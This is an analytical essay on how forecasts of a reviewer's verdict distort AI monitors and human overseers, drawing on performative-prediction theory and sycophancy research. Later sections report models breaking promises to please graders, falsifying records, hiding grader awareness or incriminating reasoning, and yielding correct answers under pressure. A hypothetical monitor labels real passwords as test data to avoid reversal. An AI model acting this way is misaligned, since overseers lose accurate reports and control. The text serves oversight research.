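In *Strategic Judging Under the United States Sentencing Guidelines* (2005 working paper, published 2007), Schanzenbach and Tiller predicted that judges would choose between these tools with the appeal court in mind. Their results largely supported this. Judges were more likely to use departures when the circuit above them shared their party leaning, but they used adjustments to reach the sentences they preferred whether or not it did.

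This shows that close review restrained judges' use of departures but not their use of adjustments. It is weaker evidence that judges switched from departures to adjustments, which would require them to use more adjustments when departures became risky. As in Olson and Rivero's study, some judges may also have been following the circuit's precedents without fearing reversal.

*Preferences Towards Leniency Under Mandatory Criminal Sentencing Guidelines* (Nutting, 2016) gives a reason to think that officials distorted the facts. Among convicted drug traffickers, those who faced harsher charges were officially found to have played smaller roles in their conspiracies. Judges or prosecutors would produce this pattern if they were trying to soften the longest sentences. But some of the findings may have been accurate, since a courier caught with a large load might face a severe charge despite having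 a minor role.

Appeals judges show a similar pattern. Smith (2014), in *Law, Fact, and the Threat of Reversal From Above*, used computer analysis of text to measure how much disputes over government agencies' actions depended on facts or on law. Judges' ideology influenced the outcome more in cases that depended heavily on facts than in cases that depended heavily on law. Smith's explanation is that the Supreme Court is less likely to review factual disputes, so judges feel freer to follow their own preferences. But legal rules may also constrain judges even without review, and factual disputes may leave more room for honest disagreement.

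In these studies, avoiding review leaves judges free to act on bias as well as on independent judgment. A judge who slants the facts to get the sentence she prefers has resisted the higher court, but she is no longer reporting what her evidence shows.

A verdict forecast could make this kind of evasion easier if it covered the overseer's reasons as well as its decisions. Suppose a tool shows the monitor that the engineer overturns 40% of passes explained as "exception to policy" but only 5% of those explained as "test data". A monitor inclined to pass a file and avoid reversals would do best to call the contents test data. Fewer decisions would then seem worth questioning to the engineer, and the company's log would record real passwords as fake ones.

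## Forecasts that change the verdicts they predict

A company that keeps its forecasting tool up to date will train it on past verdicts. If earlier forecasts helped produce those verdicts, the new version learns partly from the effects of the old one. The Brazilian study of appeals avoided this problem because the panels had decided all the cases before the models came out, but it is harder to avoid with a tool that overseers use every day.

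*Performative prediction* occurs when publishing or using a forecast changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. A forecast can also make itself wrong, as when drivers hear that a road will be clear and crowd onto it.

### Can a public forecast come true?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that no public forecast of the economy could be accurate, because people would react to it and prove it wrong. Two papers answered him in 1954, both concluding that a forecast can come true even though people react to it. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, considered price forecasts. Herbert Simon considered election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the expected winner or the underdog.

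*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a proof that can be drawn on a square. The forecast flag rate runs along the bottom and the resulting flag rate runs up the side, both from 0 to 100%, so correct forecasts lie on the diagonal. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, and a forecast at that point comes true.

The proof doesn't show how to find that point. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster might never find the correct forecast, because doing so requires knowing exactly how people respond, including how far they believe the forecast. In more complex settings, a correct forecast may not exist. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast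 can be impossible unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

### The distribution map

Companies usually deal with the problem by retraining, which means using a model, collecting new data, fitting the model again and repeating. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) shows when this process converges on a stable model.

Let *θ* stand for the settings of a forecasting model, such as the weight it puts on each feature of a file. The *distribution map* *D*(*θ*) gives the cases and outcomes that appear once people start using model *θ*. Ordinary machine learning assumes that *D*(*θ*) is the same for every *θ*. Let *z* be one case with its outcome, and let ℓ(*z*; *θ*) be the *loss*, a penalty for how badly the model predicts that case. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

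PR(*θ*) = E<sub>*z*∼*D*(*θ*)</sub>[ℓ(*z*; *θ*)].

Because *θ* appears twice in this formula, a model can lower its risk by predicting outcomes better or by making them easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these "learning" and "steering".

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it already best fits the data that its own use produces, so retraining returns the same model. A company can check for stability with the data it has. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that optimality is much harder to establish, because the company would need to know how every other model would perform on the data its own use would produce.

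Perdomo and colleagues' biased-coin example shows the difference between stable and optimal models. Suppose half of the uploads come from contractors and half from employees, and an engineer without a forecast flags 70% of the contractors' files and 30% of the employees'. With a forecast, each flag rate moves by a fifth of the gap between the forecast and 50%. The stable model forecasts 75% for contractors and 25% for employees, and the engineer flags exactly those shares. The optimal model forecasts about 83.3% and 16.7%, but the engineer flags 76.7% and 23.3%. The optimal model is wrong by nearly seven points on both groups, but its squared error is slightly lower than the stable model's because its forecasts make the verdicts more predictable. Both models exaggerate the engineer's original distinction between the two groups.

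### Why retraining can converge

How far the data move depends on the *sensitivity*, *ε*. The distribution map is *ε*-sensitive if, for any two models *θ* and *θ*′,

*W*<sub>1</sub>(*D*(*θ*), *D*(*θ*′)) ≤ *ε*‖*θ* − *θ*′‖.

The right side is *ε* times the distance between the two models' settings. *W*<sub>1</sub> is the "earth mover's distance", the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting how much probability moves and how far. For a flag-or-pass verdict, *W*<sub>1</sub> is the difference between the two flag rates. So if the model forecasts a single flag rate and *ε* is 0.5, raising the forecast by 10 points changes the actual rate by at most 5 points.

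Two more numbers describe the loss. Training looks for the settings where the loss is lowest, which is where its slope is zero. *β* limits how much that slope can change when the data change. *γ* is the least curvature of the loss, and a high *γ* means a steep-sided bowl whose lowest point is hard to shift. The argument for convergence then takes three steps:

1. If two models are a distance *d* apart, the data they produce differ by at most *εd*.
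2. That difference in the data changes the slope of the average loss by at most *βεd*.
3. The slope rises by at least *γ* for each unit of movement, so the lowest point shifts by at most *βεd*/*γ*.

Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by *εβ*/*γ* or less. If *ε* is below *γ*/*β*, that factor is below 1, and retraining converges on a single stable model from any starting point. If *ε* is higher, retraining may never converge. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues found the same sharp threshold for models that take one small training step at a time in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020). In their experiments, updating the deployed model after every new case worked better when forecasts had weak effects, and collecting many cases between updates worked better when the effects were strong.

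For a forecast of a single rate, scored by squared error, *β* equals *γ*, so the condition is simply that *ε* is below 1.

The condition fails when the overseer's response to a forecast jumps. Suppose a tool forecasts reversals instead of verdicts, and an overseer changes any ruling with a forecast risk of 50% or more. The tool forecasts a risk that high for one type of ruling, so the overseer changes those rulings and the reversals stop. After retraining on the log of changed rulings, the tool forecasts no reversals, so the overseer goes back to its old rulings and the reversals return. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar mathematical example, in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever and no stable forecast exists. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), such jumps are common in practice.

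### Three routes from a forecast to later verdicts

A forecast of a reviewer's verdict is more likely to fulfil itself than to defeat itself, since an overseer that conforms makes the forecast verdict official before the reviewer looks. There are three routes by which this can affect later verdicts and forecasts:

1. The overseer's verdict sways a reviewer who sees it.
2. Conformity changes which cases reach the reviewer, and what the records contain.
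3. The company retrains the forecaster on the result.

A forecast can sway a reviewer who never sees it. Suppose the monitor copies the forecast in 95% of cases, and the engineer copies the monitor in 95%. The forecast then determines about 90% of the engineer's verdicts (0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90).

Selection works differently, because it removes verdicts from the log. Suppose the engineer examines only what the monitor flags, and the tool forecasts that the engineer would flag 5% of encrypted archives. A monitor that follows this forecast passes all the archives, so the engineer never sees another one. If a new kind of attack would now lead the engineer to flag half of them, the log contains no verdicts that could correct the forecast. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes the equivalent in lending, where a bank's later data cover only the loans it approved. Oversight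 can have both this kind of loop and what the paper calls an "outcome" loop, in which a decision changes the result itself, as when a higher interest rate causes a borrower to default.

Forecasts can also change the records that reviewers rely on. Junior auditors who know their manager's attitude list different evidence from those who don't, so an overseer who predicts a reviewer's verdict may likewise write different notes.

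In *blind review*, the reviewer decides before seeing the overseer's judgment, so that judgment cannot influence the decision. If the company also picks the reviewed cases at random, conformity can no longer affect which ones the reviewer sees. Even then, the reviewer may still work from the overseer's summary, and the coding agents may start sending more files of the kind that the monitor passes.

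The company can then retrain the forecaster on verdicts that the forecasts have barely influenced, which makes retraining much safer. But this doesn't make the overseer independent, because the forecaster will get better at predicting what the reviewer really thinks, and a more accurate forecast gives an overseer that tries to avoid being reversed more reason to conform.

### A 30-point error that looks like 3 points

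Take a reviewer who would flag 30% of cases without any outside influence. The forecaster gives one number, *θ*, for the share of cases the reviewer will flag. The reviewer ends up following the forecast in a share *ε* of cases and judges the rest alone, so the flag rate is

(1 − *ε*) × 0.3 + *εθ*.

Suppose *ε* is 0.9 and a badly trained tool forecasts a 60% flag rate. The reviewer then flags 0.03 + 0.54, or 57%. The forecast is 30 points above the 30% the reviewer would have flagged without it, but only 3 points above the actual rate. In a sample of 1,000 verdicts, a flag rate near 57% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so someone running an ordinary accuracy check could easily attribute the 3-point gap to chance.

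If the company retrains the tool after every round, each new forecast equals the last flag rate:

| Rounds of retraining | Forecast | Reviewer's flag rate | Visible error | Distance from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 57.0% | 3.0 points | 30.0 points |
| 1 | 57.0% | 54.3% | 2.7 points | 27.0 points |
| 5 | 47.7% | 45.9% | 1.8 points | 17.7 points |
| 10 | 40.5% | 39.4% | 1.0 point | 10.5 points |
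| 20 | 33.6% | 33.3% | 0.4 points | 3.6 points |

Retraining leads back to 30% because *ε* is below 1, but each round removes only a tenth of the error. A company that retrains every month would still have a forecast of about 48% after five months. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) notes that convergence generally slows as the feedback approaches full strength. Halving the error takes one round when *ε* is 0.5, seven when it is 0.9, and 69 when it is 0.99.

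At *ε* = 1, the error never shrinks. A forecast of 10% produces a flag rate of 10%, and a forecast of 90% produces a rate of 90%, so both forecasts appear perfectly accurate.

### When only missed violations bring punishment

The reviewer in that example gives in to forecasts of "flag" and "pass" equally. Many real reviewers have more to fear from one kind of mistake. Suppose an engineer gets into trouble for missing a leak but never for a false alarm. A forecast of "flag" then turns some of the engineer's passes into flags, while a forecast of "pass" never makes the engineer withdraw a flag. Let the flag rate be

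0.3 + 0.5*θ*.

This time the tool starts by forecasting 30%, the engineer's flag rate without a forecast. Seeing that forecast raises the engineer's flag rate to 45%. The company sees that the forecast was 15 points too low and retrains the tool to forecast 45%, which raises the rate to 52.5%. The next forecasts are 52.5%, 56.3%, 58.1% and 59.1%, and they settle at 60%, where the forecast equals the resulting flag rate (0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6).

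The tool now seems perfectly calibrated, but the rate it predicts is twice what the engineer would have reached alone. If the engineer originally flagged every real leak and nothing else, half of the flags are now false alarms. Each retraining step also looked like a correction, because the old forecast was lower than the rate of flags in the log.

Good calibration after the tool is in use is therefore weak evidence that it predicts the reviewer's own judgment. A stronger check also uses verdicts from before the tool arrived. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that if a medical forecasting model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatments, it hasn't changed the outcomes. The 60% forecast would fail that check because it was 30 points too high for the engineer's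 original verdicts.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that a harmful model can remain good at ranking cases. In their main example, a hospital forecasts how long cancer patients will live and gives radiotherapy only to those with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment, even though it helps them most. They then die sooner, which makes the model better at separating long survivors from short ones.

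### Recovering the reviewer's own judgment

A company may be able to measure the feedback from its own records. Hardt (2026) shows in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that three successive forecasts are enough for a class of models that includes both of these loops. In the engineer's case, the forecasts were 30%, 45% and 52.5%. They rose by 15 points and then by half as much, 7.5 points, so the feedback strength is 0.5. Subtracting half of the first forecast from the second leaves 30%, the part of the flag rate that doesn't depend on the forecast.

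The same calculation for the other loop, with forecasts of 60%, 57% and 54.3%, gives a feedback strength of 0.9 and a remainder of 3%. The remainder is the share of cases the reviewer would flag after a forecast of zero. That reviewer follows forecasts in both directions, so they would flag far more cases, 30%, if they saw no forecast. The company can't tell from the three forecasts which kind of reviewer it has, but it could find out by withholding the forecast from some cases at random.

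The method also works only if conditions stay the same from one round to the next and the data are precise. With 1,000 verdicts a round, nobody could reliably tell a change of 3 points from one of 2.7.

Hardt's main result is more encouraging. If part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model, retraining with a suitable penalty on large forecasts converges towards that part, however strong the feedback is. In the engineer's case, the right penalty would make the forecast settle at 30%, the engineer's own rate. But the engineer would then flag 45%, so the forecast would look 15 points too low. Someone who judged the tool by its calibration would probably remove the penalty.

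Forecasts can also put cases in the wrong order when they influence some verdicts more than others. Suppose the engineer alone would flag 30% of spreadsheets and 20% of log files, but is surer about spreadsheets. A 10-point rise in the forecast then raises the engineer's flag rate by 2 points for spreadsheets and 6 for log files. By Hardt's formula, the forecasts settle at 0.3/(1 − 0.2), or 37.5%, for spreadsheets and 0.2/(1 − 0.6), or 50%, for log files. The tool now ranks log files as riskier, and the engineer's verdicts match that ranking.

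### Stable forecasts and the best-scoring ones

Retraining a model until nothing changes can go very badly for a company, even though Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie close together under certain conditions. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example. With numbers filled in, the model has one setting, *θ*, which can be anywhere between −10 and 10. Using the model produces the outcome *z* = 0.75*θ*, and the loss is *θ*²/2 − *θz*.

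For a fixed outcome, the loss is lowest when *θ* equals *z*, so each round of retraining multiplies *θ* by 0.75 and the model converges on zero. But substituting *z* = 0.75*θ* into the loss gives −0.25*θ*², which is highest at zero. A model that starts at 10 has a loss of −25. Retraining raises the loss to about −14, then to about −8, and it eventually approaches zero, the worst possible result, even though each step is the best response to the latest data. A wider range of settings would make the gap between this result and the best possible one arbitrarily large.

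Miller and colleagues built the loss to make this point, and ordinary squared error behaves differently. It has its own problem in oversight, though, as the loop with *ε* = 0.9 shows:

| Forecast for every case | Reviewer's flag rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 0.03 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| 60% | 57% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 93% | 0.07 |

The stable forecast of 30% leaves the reviewer's flag rate unchanged. The optimal forecast is zero, because it leads the reviewer to pass nearly everything, which makes the verdicts easy to predict. With this forecast, a reviewer who would have caught 30 leaks alone catches 3. Performative risk measures how well the model predicts the verdicts it helps to cause, so the optimum can be much worse than the stable point for a company that wants good oversight.

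Retraining on the log isn't a search for such forecasts, since it treats the logged verdicts as fixed. A forecaster rewarded for the accuracy of its live forecasts might find them. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) analyses the same formula with an expert who knows the true probability. Under a *strictly proper* scoring rule, experts normally get their best expected score by reporting the true probability. Chan proves that no such rule ensures this once forecasts pull outcomes towards them, unless the true probability is 0, 50% or 100%. Experts instead gain by forecasting too low when the true probability is below 50% and too high when it is above.

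Audits that penalize dishonest forecasts reduce the exaggeration. Chan finds that paying a flat fee and relying on audits alone would remove it, but this requires an auditor who can tell how far a forecast is from the truth. Chan is also unsure how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

### Forecasts that pass every test

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the strongest modern answer to Morgenstern. A forecaster can always find predictions that match the outcomes they cause, though it may have to choose at random between several predictions. This is true even if a small change in the prediction causes a large change in how people respond. The match can hold within many groups of cases as well as overall, and finding such forecasts takes about as much data as learning to predict outcomes that forecasts don't affect.

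Perdomo then shows that this guarantees little. In an oversight version of the example, a reviewer flags one percentage point more cases than forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point fewer when it is above 50%. No single forecast can be exactly right, but a tool can choose at random between 50% and slightly above 50%, and the reviewer will flag half the cases on average. No test that treats nearly equal forecasts nearly alike can distinguish the tool's predictions from the real verdicts.

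Yet those forecasts explain none of the variation in the verdicts, which are as unpredictable as coin flips. Their squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible here. A forecast of zero would have an error of 0.01, because the reviewer would then flag 1% of cases. Calibration alone therefore doesn't guarantee a useful forecast, and choosing forecasts for low error may lead the reviewer to approve nearly everything.

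### Where the response comes from

These results take the reviewer's response as given. They show what follows if *ε* is 0.9, but don't explain why a reviewer would follow a forecast that often or what would make it follow less. For the overseer, that depends on its incentive to conform. All the values of *ε* in these loops are invented, and the theorems don't determine the real ones.

The response may also change over time. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that in the standard theory, people react to each model as if it were the first. Real reviewers remember how a tool has performed. In the loop that started at 60%, the visible error would shrink from 3 points to 2, and reviewers might reasonably come to trust the tool more. If they began to follow it completely after five rounds, *ε* would rise to 1 and the flag rate would stay at about 48% for good. Reviewers who rarely judge a case alone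 may also lose the skill, and then switching the forecast off wouldn't restore the original 30%.

The theory also treats the verdict as the outcome to predict, as it would a loan default, but a verdict can be mistaken. If a reviewer is wrong about 30% of the files, a forecast that matches every verdict is wrong about those files too. Forecasts that change verdicts also aren't always harmful. The engineer who went from flagging 30% of uploads to 60% produced many false alarms if only 30% were leaks. But if 60% were leaks, the engineer had been missing half of them, and the forecasts may have corrected that. The log would look the same in both cases, so someone has to check the files to find out which happened.

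## AI overseers trained on or shown a reviewer's verdict

An AI monitor trained on an engineer's past verdicts learns to predict that engineer's judgments as part of learning its job. A judge can ignore a forecast of how a reviewer will rule, and a court can stop supplying it, but the monitor's forecast comes from its training. A company that wants a second opinion free of the engineer's influence may therefore have to train another monitor.

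### Learning from the reviewer's labels

Suppose a company has a log of 100,000 uploads that engineers passed or flagged. It trains a monitor to give each file *x* a score *s*(*x*) between 0 and 1. Let *y* be 1 if the engineer flagged the file and 0 if the engineer passed it. Training adjusts the monitor to lower the average of

−*y* log *s*(*x*) − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *s*(*x*)).

This penalty is smallest when *s*(*x*) equals the share of files like *x* that engineers flag. The score forecasts the engineers' verdict, because nothing in the formula depends on whether the file really was a leak. This is true even if the company calls the score "risk of a leak".

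A reward model learns in a similar way from pairs of answers. It gives answers A and B the scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, and predicts that a human labeller will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>). Training adjusts the scores to fit the labellers' choices. If labellers tend to prefer confident answers to correct ones, confident answers get higher scores.

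The monitor copies some of the engineers' mistakes more than others. Suppose engineers judge each file correctly 70% of the time and their mistakes are random. The monitor learns to score leaks 0.7 and harmless files 0.3. If it flags everything above 0.5, it judges every file correctly.

Suppose a monitor learns from people like the testers in Anthropic's coding study, who approved most of the dangerous commands. The monitor gives those commands a score of about 0.14 and passes all of them, so it does worse than the testers, who rejected some. Training on verdicts can make reviewers' consistent mistakes worse, even though it can average out random ones.

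In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed building agents that act on a forecast of human approval. His "approval-directed" agent takes whichever action a particular person would rate most highly after considering it at length. The lengthy consideration matters because a log of quick verdicts records what engineers approve when they are busy, which may differ from what they would approve after an hour's thought.

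When OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, it screened applicants partly by how often their rankings of answers matched its researchers'. This is a sensible way to find careful workers if the researchers are usually right, but it also rejects applicants who disagree with them for good reasons. The labels can then match the researchers' views even if no labeller changes an answer to fit those views.

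### What is left of the monitor's own evidence

A monitor that flags every file with a score above 0.5 can't be independent of the forecast, because two files with the same score always get the same verdict. The underlying model may still contain information that its verdicts no longer reflect.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much a model keeps of what it knew. They had small "supervisor" models label the training data for larger "student" models, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. These are the average accuracies:

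| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on the correct answers | 86.3% |

The students did better than the supervisors whose labels they learned from. Goel and colleagues looked at questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on the correct answers got right. A student that perfectly copied its supervisor would have got all of these wrong, but the students trained on the supervisor's labels got 71.9% right. On questions where the supervisor was right and the student trained on correct answers was wrong, these students got 42.2% right, so they also learned from the supervisor.

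This result is encouraging for a monitor that is more accurate than its engineers, but it depended partly on a training method that gave some weight to the students' own confident answers. A monitor trained only to match the log might keep less of its advantage. The students also gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from the supervisor's, so a monitor that already makes the engineers' mistakes has less to gain from their labels.

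### Changing an answer after a rebuttal

Other AI overseers answer a question themselves before seeing someone else's answer. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about medicine, logic, common sense and academic subjects. For each model, they chose questions on which its first answer differed from another model's, selecting them so that the first answer was right about half the time. When the first answer was wrong, the other model's was always right.

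In some trials a user challenged the model's first answer. In others, the model saw the question and both answers together and had to pick the more accurate one. These are the average shares of trials in which a model chose the other answer:

| How the model saw the other answer | Its own answer was right | Its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side | 31% | 56% |
| Formal challenge, answer only | 16% | 32% |
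| Formal challenge with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 43% | 65% |
| "The answer should be C." | 76% | 93% |

The most persuasive challenge was a flat statement with no argument. GPT-4.1 abandoned a correct answer 13% of the time when it compared that answer side by side with the alternative, but 47% of the time when a user told it what the answer should be. Argument quality still mattered. When Kim and Khashabi had another model grade the arguments in 319 of the fully reasoned challenges, the successful ones were on average slightly better argued than the original answers, and the unsuccessful ones were worse.

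Every kind of challenge made the models more accurate overall, but that depended on half of their first answers being wrong. In the two-outcome model's 1,000 uploads, with *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.7, the monitor and the engineer disagree about 380, and the monitor is right about 240 of those. If the engineer says "it should be a pass" or "it should be a flag", and the monitor gives in as often as these models did, it will abandon about 182 right judgments and correct about 130 wrong ones, so its accuracy will fall from 80% to 75%. If it compares the two answers side by side instead, its accuracy will stay at about 80%.

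These rates come from quiz questions and from models that are now old, so they probably overstate how easily current models give in. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, is much lower than in Sonnet 4.6. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.)

The models also faced no penalty for disagreeing with the user. Some may have treated the user as better informed, while others may have learned in training that agreeing with users is rewarded. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It does suggest an easy precaution, which is to show the monitor the engineer's view as one of two answers, with neither attributed to anyone.

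Counting changed verdicts can miss cases where an overseer partly gives in. *SPINE* (2026), which tests how well models withstand repeated pressure, scores each reply from 4, for firmly rejecting a false claim, to 0, for asserting it outright. It also records whether the reply still includes the correct claim, because a model can leave that out without endorsing the false one. A monitor might similarly keep its flag but leave the password out of its explanation, as auditors who expected to meet a trusting manager listed almost no evidence against the client.

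### One model against a majority

A model can also face several other models that agree with one another. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) introduced BenchForm, a benchmark that tests groups of models for conformity under five ways of interacting. The paper treats conformity as possibly useful as well as harmful, which seems right.

Suppose one monitor labels a file a leak and four others label it harmless. Each is right 80% of the time, and half of all files are leaks. If their mistakes are independent, the four are 64 times as likely to be right as the one, so the one should adopt their verdict. But if the four always make the same mistakes, they count as a single verdict, and the odds are even. Whether a model should follow a majority therefore depends on how many independent verdicts the majority contains.

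### Mistakes that models share

AI models share a lot of mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer:

| Set of results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
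| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even people who never met would choose the same ones more often than random choice predicts. Mistakes in the answer key would also count as shared errors. But neither explains why some pairs of models share many more errors than others. On the Hugging Face questions, agreement on wrong answers was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same basic architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

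Goel and colleagues had found the same trend a few months earlier among 130 models, comparing each only with models of similar ability from other developers. Their measure of similarity corrects for the agreement one would expect from two accurate models anyway:

*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

If a monitor is right 80% of the time, an AI reviewer is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 62% of uploads and *κ* is zero. If they instead agree on 74%, *κ* is (0.74 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62), or about 0.32. The full version of *κ* also uses the probabilities that models give to each answer and counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

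Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after adjusting for the models' accuracy. The nine judges had no answer key when they marked 39 models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions. For instance, one judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of the answers from a Llama model that was considerably more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. These are correlations, and nobody has yet tested whether similarity causes the higher marks by making a model less similar to its judge without changing anything else about it.

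Kim and colleagues found a related bias when they used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. That model overrated less accurate models because it counted their wrong answers as right when it had made the same mistakes. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed.

The monitor and the AI reviewer can agree without conforming. Even with no forecast and no penalty for disagreeing, both may pass a file because they misread the same line of code. Suppose they agree on 74% of uploads when neither knows the other's verdict, and on 90% after the monitor gets a forecast. The forecast can account for only the 16-point rise. Someone who assumed their mistakes were independent would expect 62% agreement without the forecast, and so would attribute a 28-point rise to it.

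Retraining the monitor without a penalty for reversals would also help to separate the two, because misread code would still be misread.

### Models that reason about their graders

Developers train many models by *reinforcement learning*, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that does what the grader rewards looks exactly like one that does what the developers intended. Similarly, a judge's agreement with the appeal court doesn't show whether the judge is honest or frightened.

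In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards from the effect of its beliefs about what its developer wants. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but the way to finish the task was to break that promise.

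The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's behaviour depended much more than the early version's on what it believed about its grader.

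This is the closest thing to a test of reversal aversion in an AI system. The task stayed the same, and only the beliefs about what the grader and the developers wanted changed. Deference to the developers can't explain the result, because in the documents the developers always wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so most of the effect came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty.

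The effect also appeared in a test that tempted the model to falsify records, and in harmless choices of coding style. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training that rewarded cheating on software tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. The same kind of training raised it only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, so other models may respond quite differently.

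Telling a model in its prompt what the grader prefers can give misleading results. Højmark and colleagues report that when the grader's preference conflicted with what users wanted, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code users wanted. Researchers may run into the same problem when they show an AI monitor a forecast of its reviewer's verdict and watch what it does.

### Thinking about a grader and acting on it

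A model can think about its grader without changing what it does. A March 2026 post by Schoen and Nitishinskaya on OpenAI's alignment blog uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how it will be graded or watched. Metagaming became more common during an o3 training run, but in a test where the model could lie to a safety board about its earlier survey answers, the rate of misaligned actions was about the same at the end of the run as at the start.

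Later safety training reduced metagaming in the record-falsifying test from 54.9% to 2.7% of attempts, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. But in a test where a high score would block the model's deployment, the training increased metagaming from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya aren't sure whether the first test improved because the model became more aligned or because it stopped writing its metagaming down. In ordinary use, written metagaming appeared in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations.

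Such counts probably miss a lot. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that frontier models very rarely mention being tested, and treats the figure as a lower bound. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5 with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. According to the June 2026 system card, awareness of a grader was common in some coding environments used for training, increased over training, and almost never appeared in the model's written reasoning. Most of this awareness was a passive expectation of being graded, but sometimes the model seemed to choose its actions to please the grader.

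Anthropic then suppressed the internal signs that the model was aware of the grader. The model became less likely to flag minor choices as judgment calls, advertise its own good conduct or announce that it was following instructions. Its reward from the graders also fell, but its solutions stayed largely the same, so the awareness mostly affected how the model presented its work. These tests used a different version of the model from the one released, and the translation tools can produce made-up details.

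Evidence on other recent models is also mixed. Claude Sonnet 5 mentions much more often than earlier models did that it is being evaluated, but Anthropic has seen only modest effects on its behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes metagaming from "oversight gaming", in which a model acts on such reasoning and so undermines what the test is supposed to measure. It also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, which makes it less reassuring to find no such reasoning there.

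*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) includes requests from users who claim to be the model's graders. For these, an AI judge records separately whether the model's reasoning mentions the grader, gives the grader as a reason to comply, or suspects a test. An overseer's reasoning needs to be labeled the same way, since "the engineer will probably pass this" could be an idle remark or the reason for the verdict.

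### A training reward in place of a career

A monitor can't lose a promotion, so anything like reversal aversion probably comes from its training. Suppose the trainers know the truth about a share *t* of the files and reward the monitor for being right about those. They reward it for matching the engineer on the rest. The monitor can't tell which files are in which group, but it can predict the engineer perfectly.

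With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.7, the monitor's evidence is right in 63% of the cases where it conflicts with the forecast. Following the evidence then earns an average reward of 0.63*t*, while following the forecast earns 0.37*t* + (1 − *t*). Following the evidence earns more only if *t* is above about 79%. A company that carefully checks half of its training files might think it had rewarded accuracy enough, but it would still be training the monitor to follow the forecast.

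Even 79% isn't enough if the monitor can tell which files the trainers have checked, because it can then follow the evidence on those files and follow the engineer on the rest. This is a realistic worry because Anthropic found that awareness of graders is concentrated in certain training environments.

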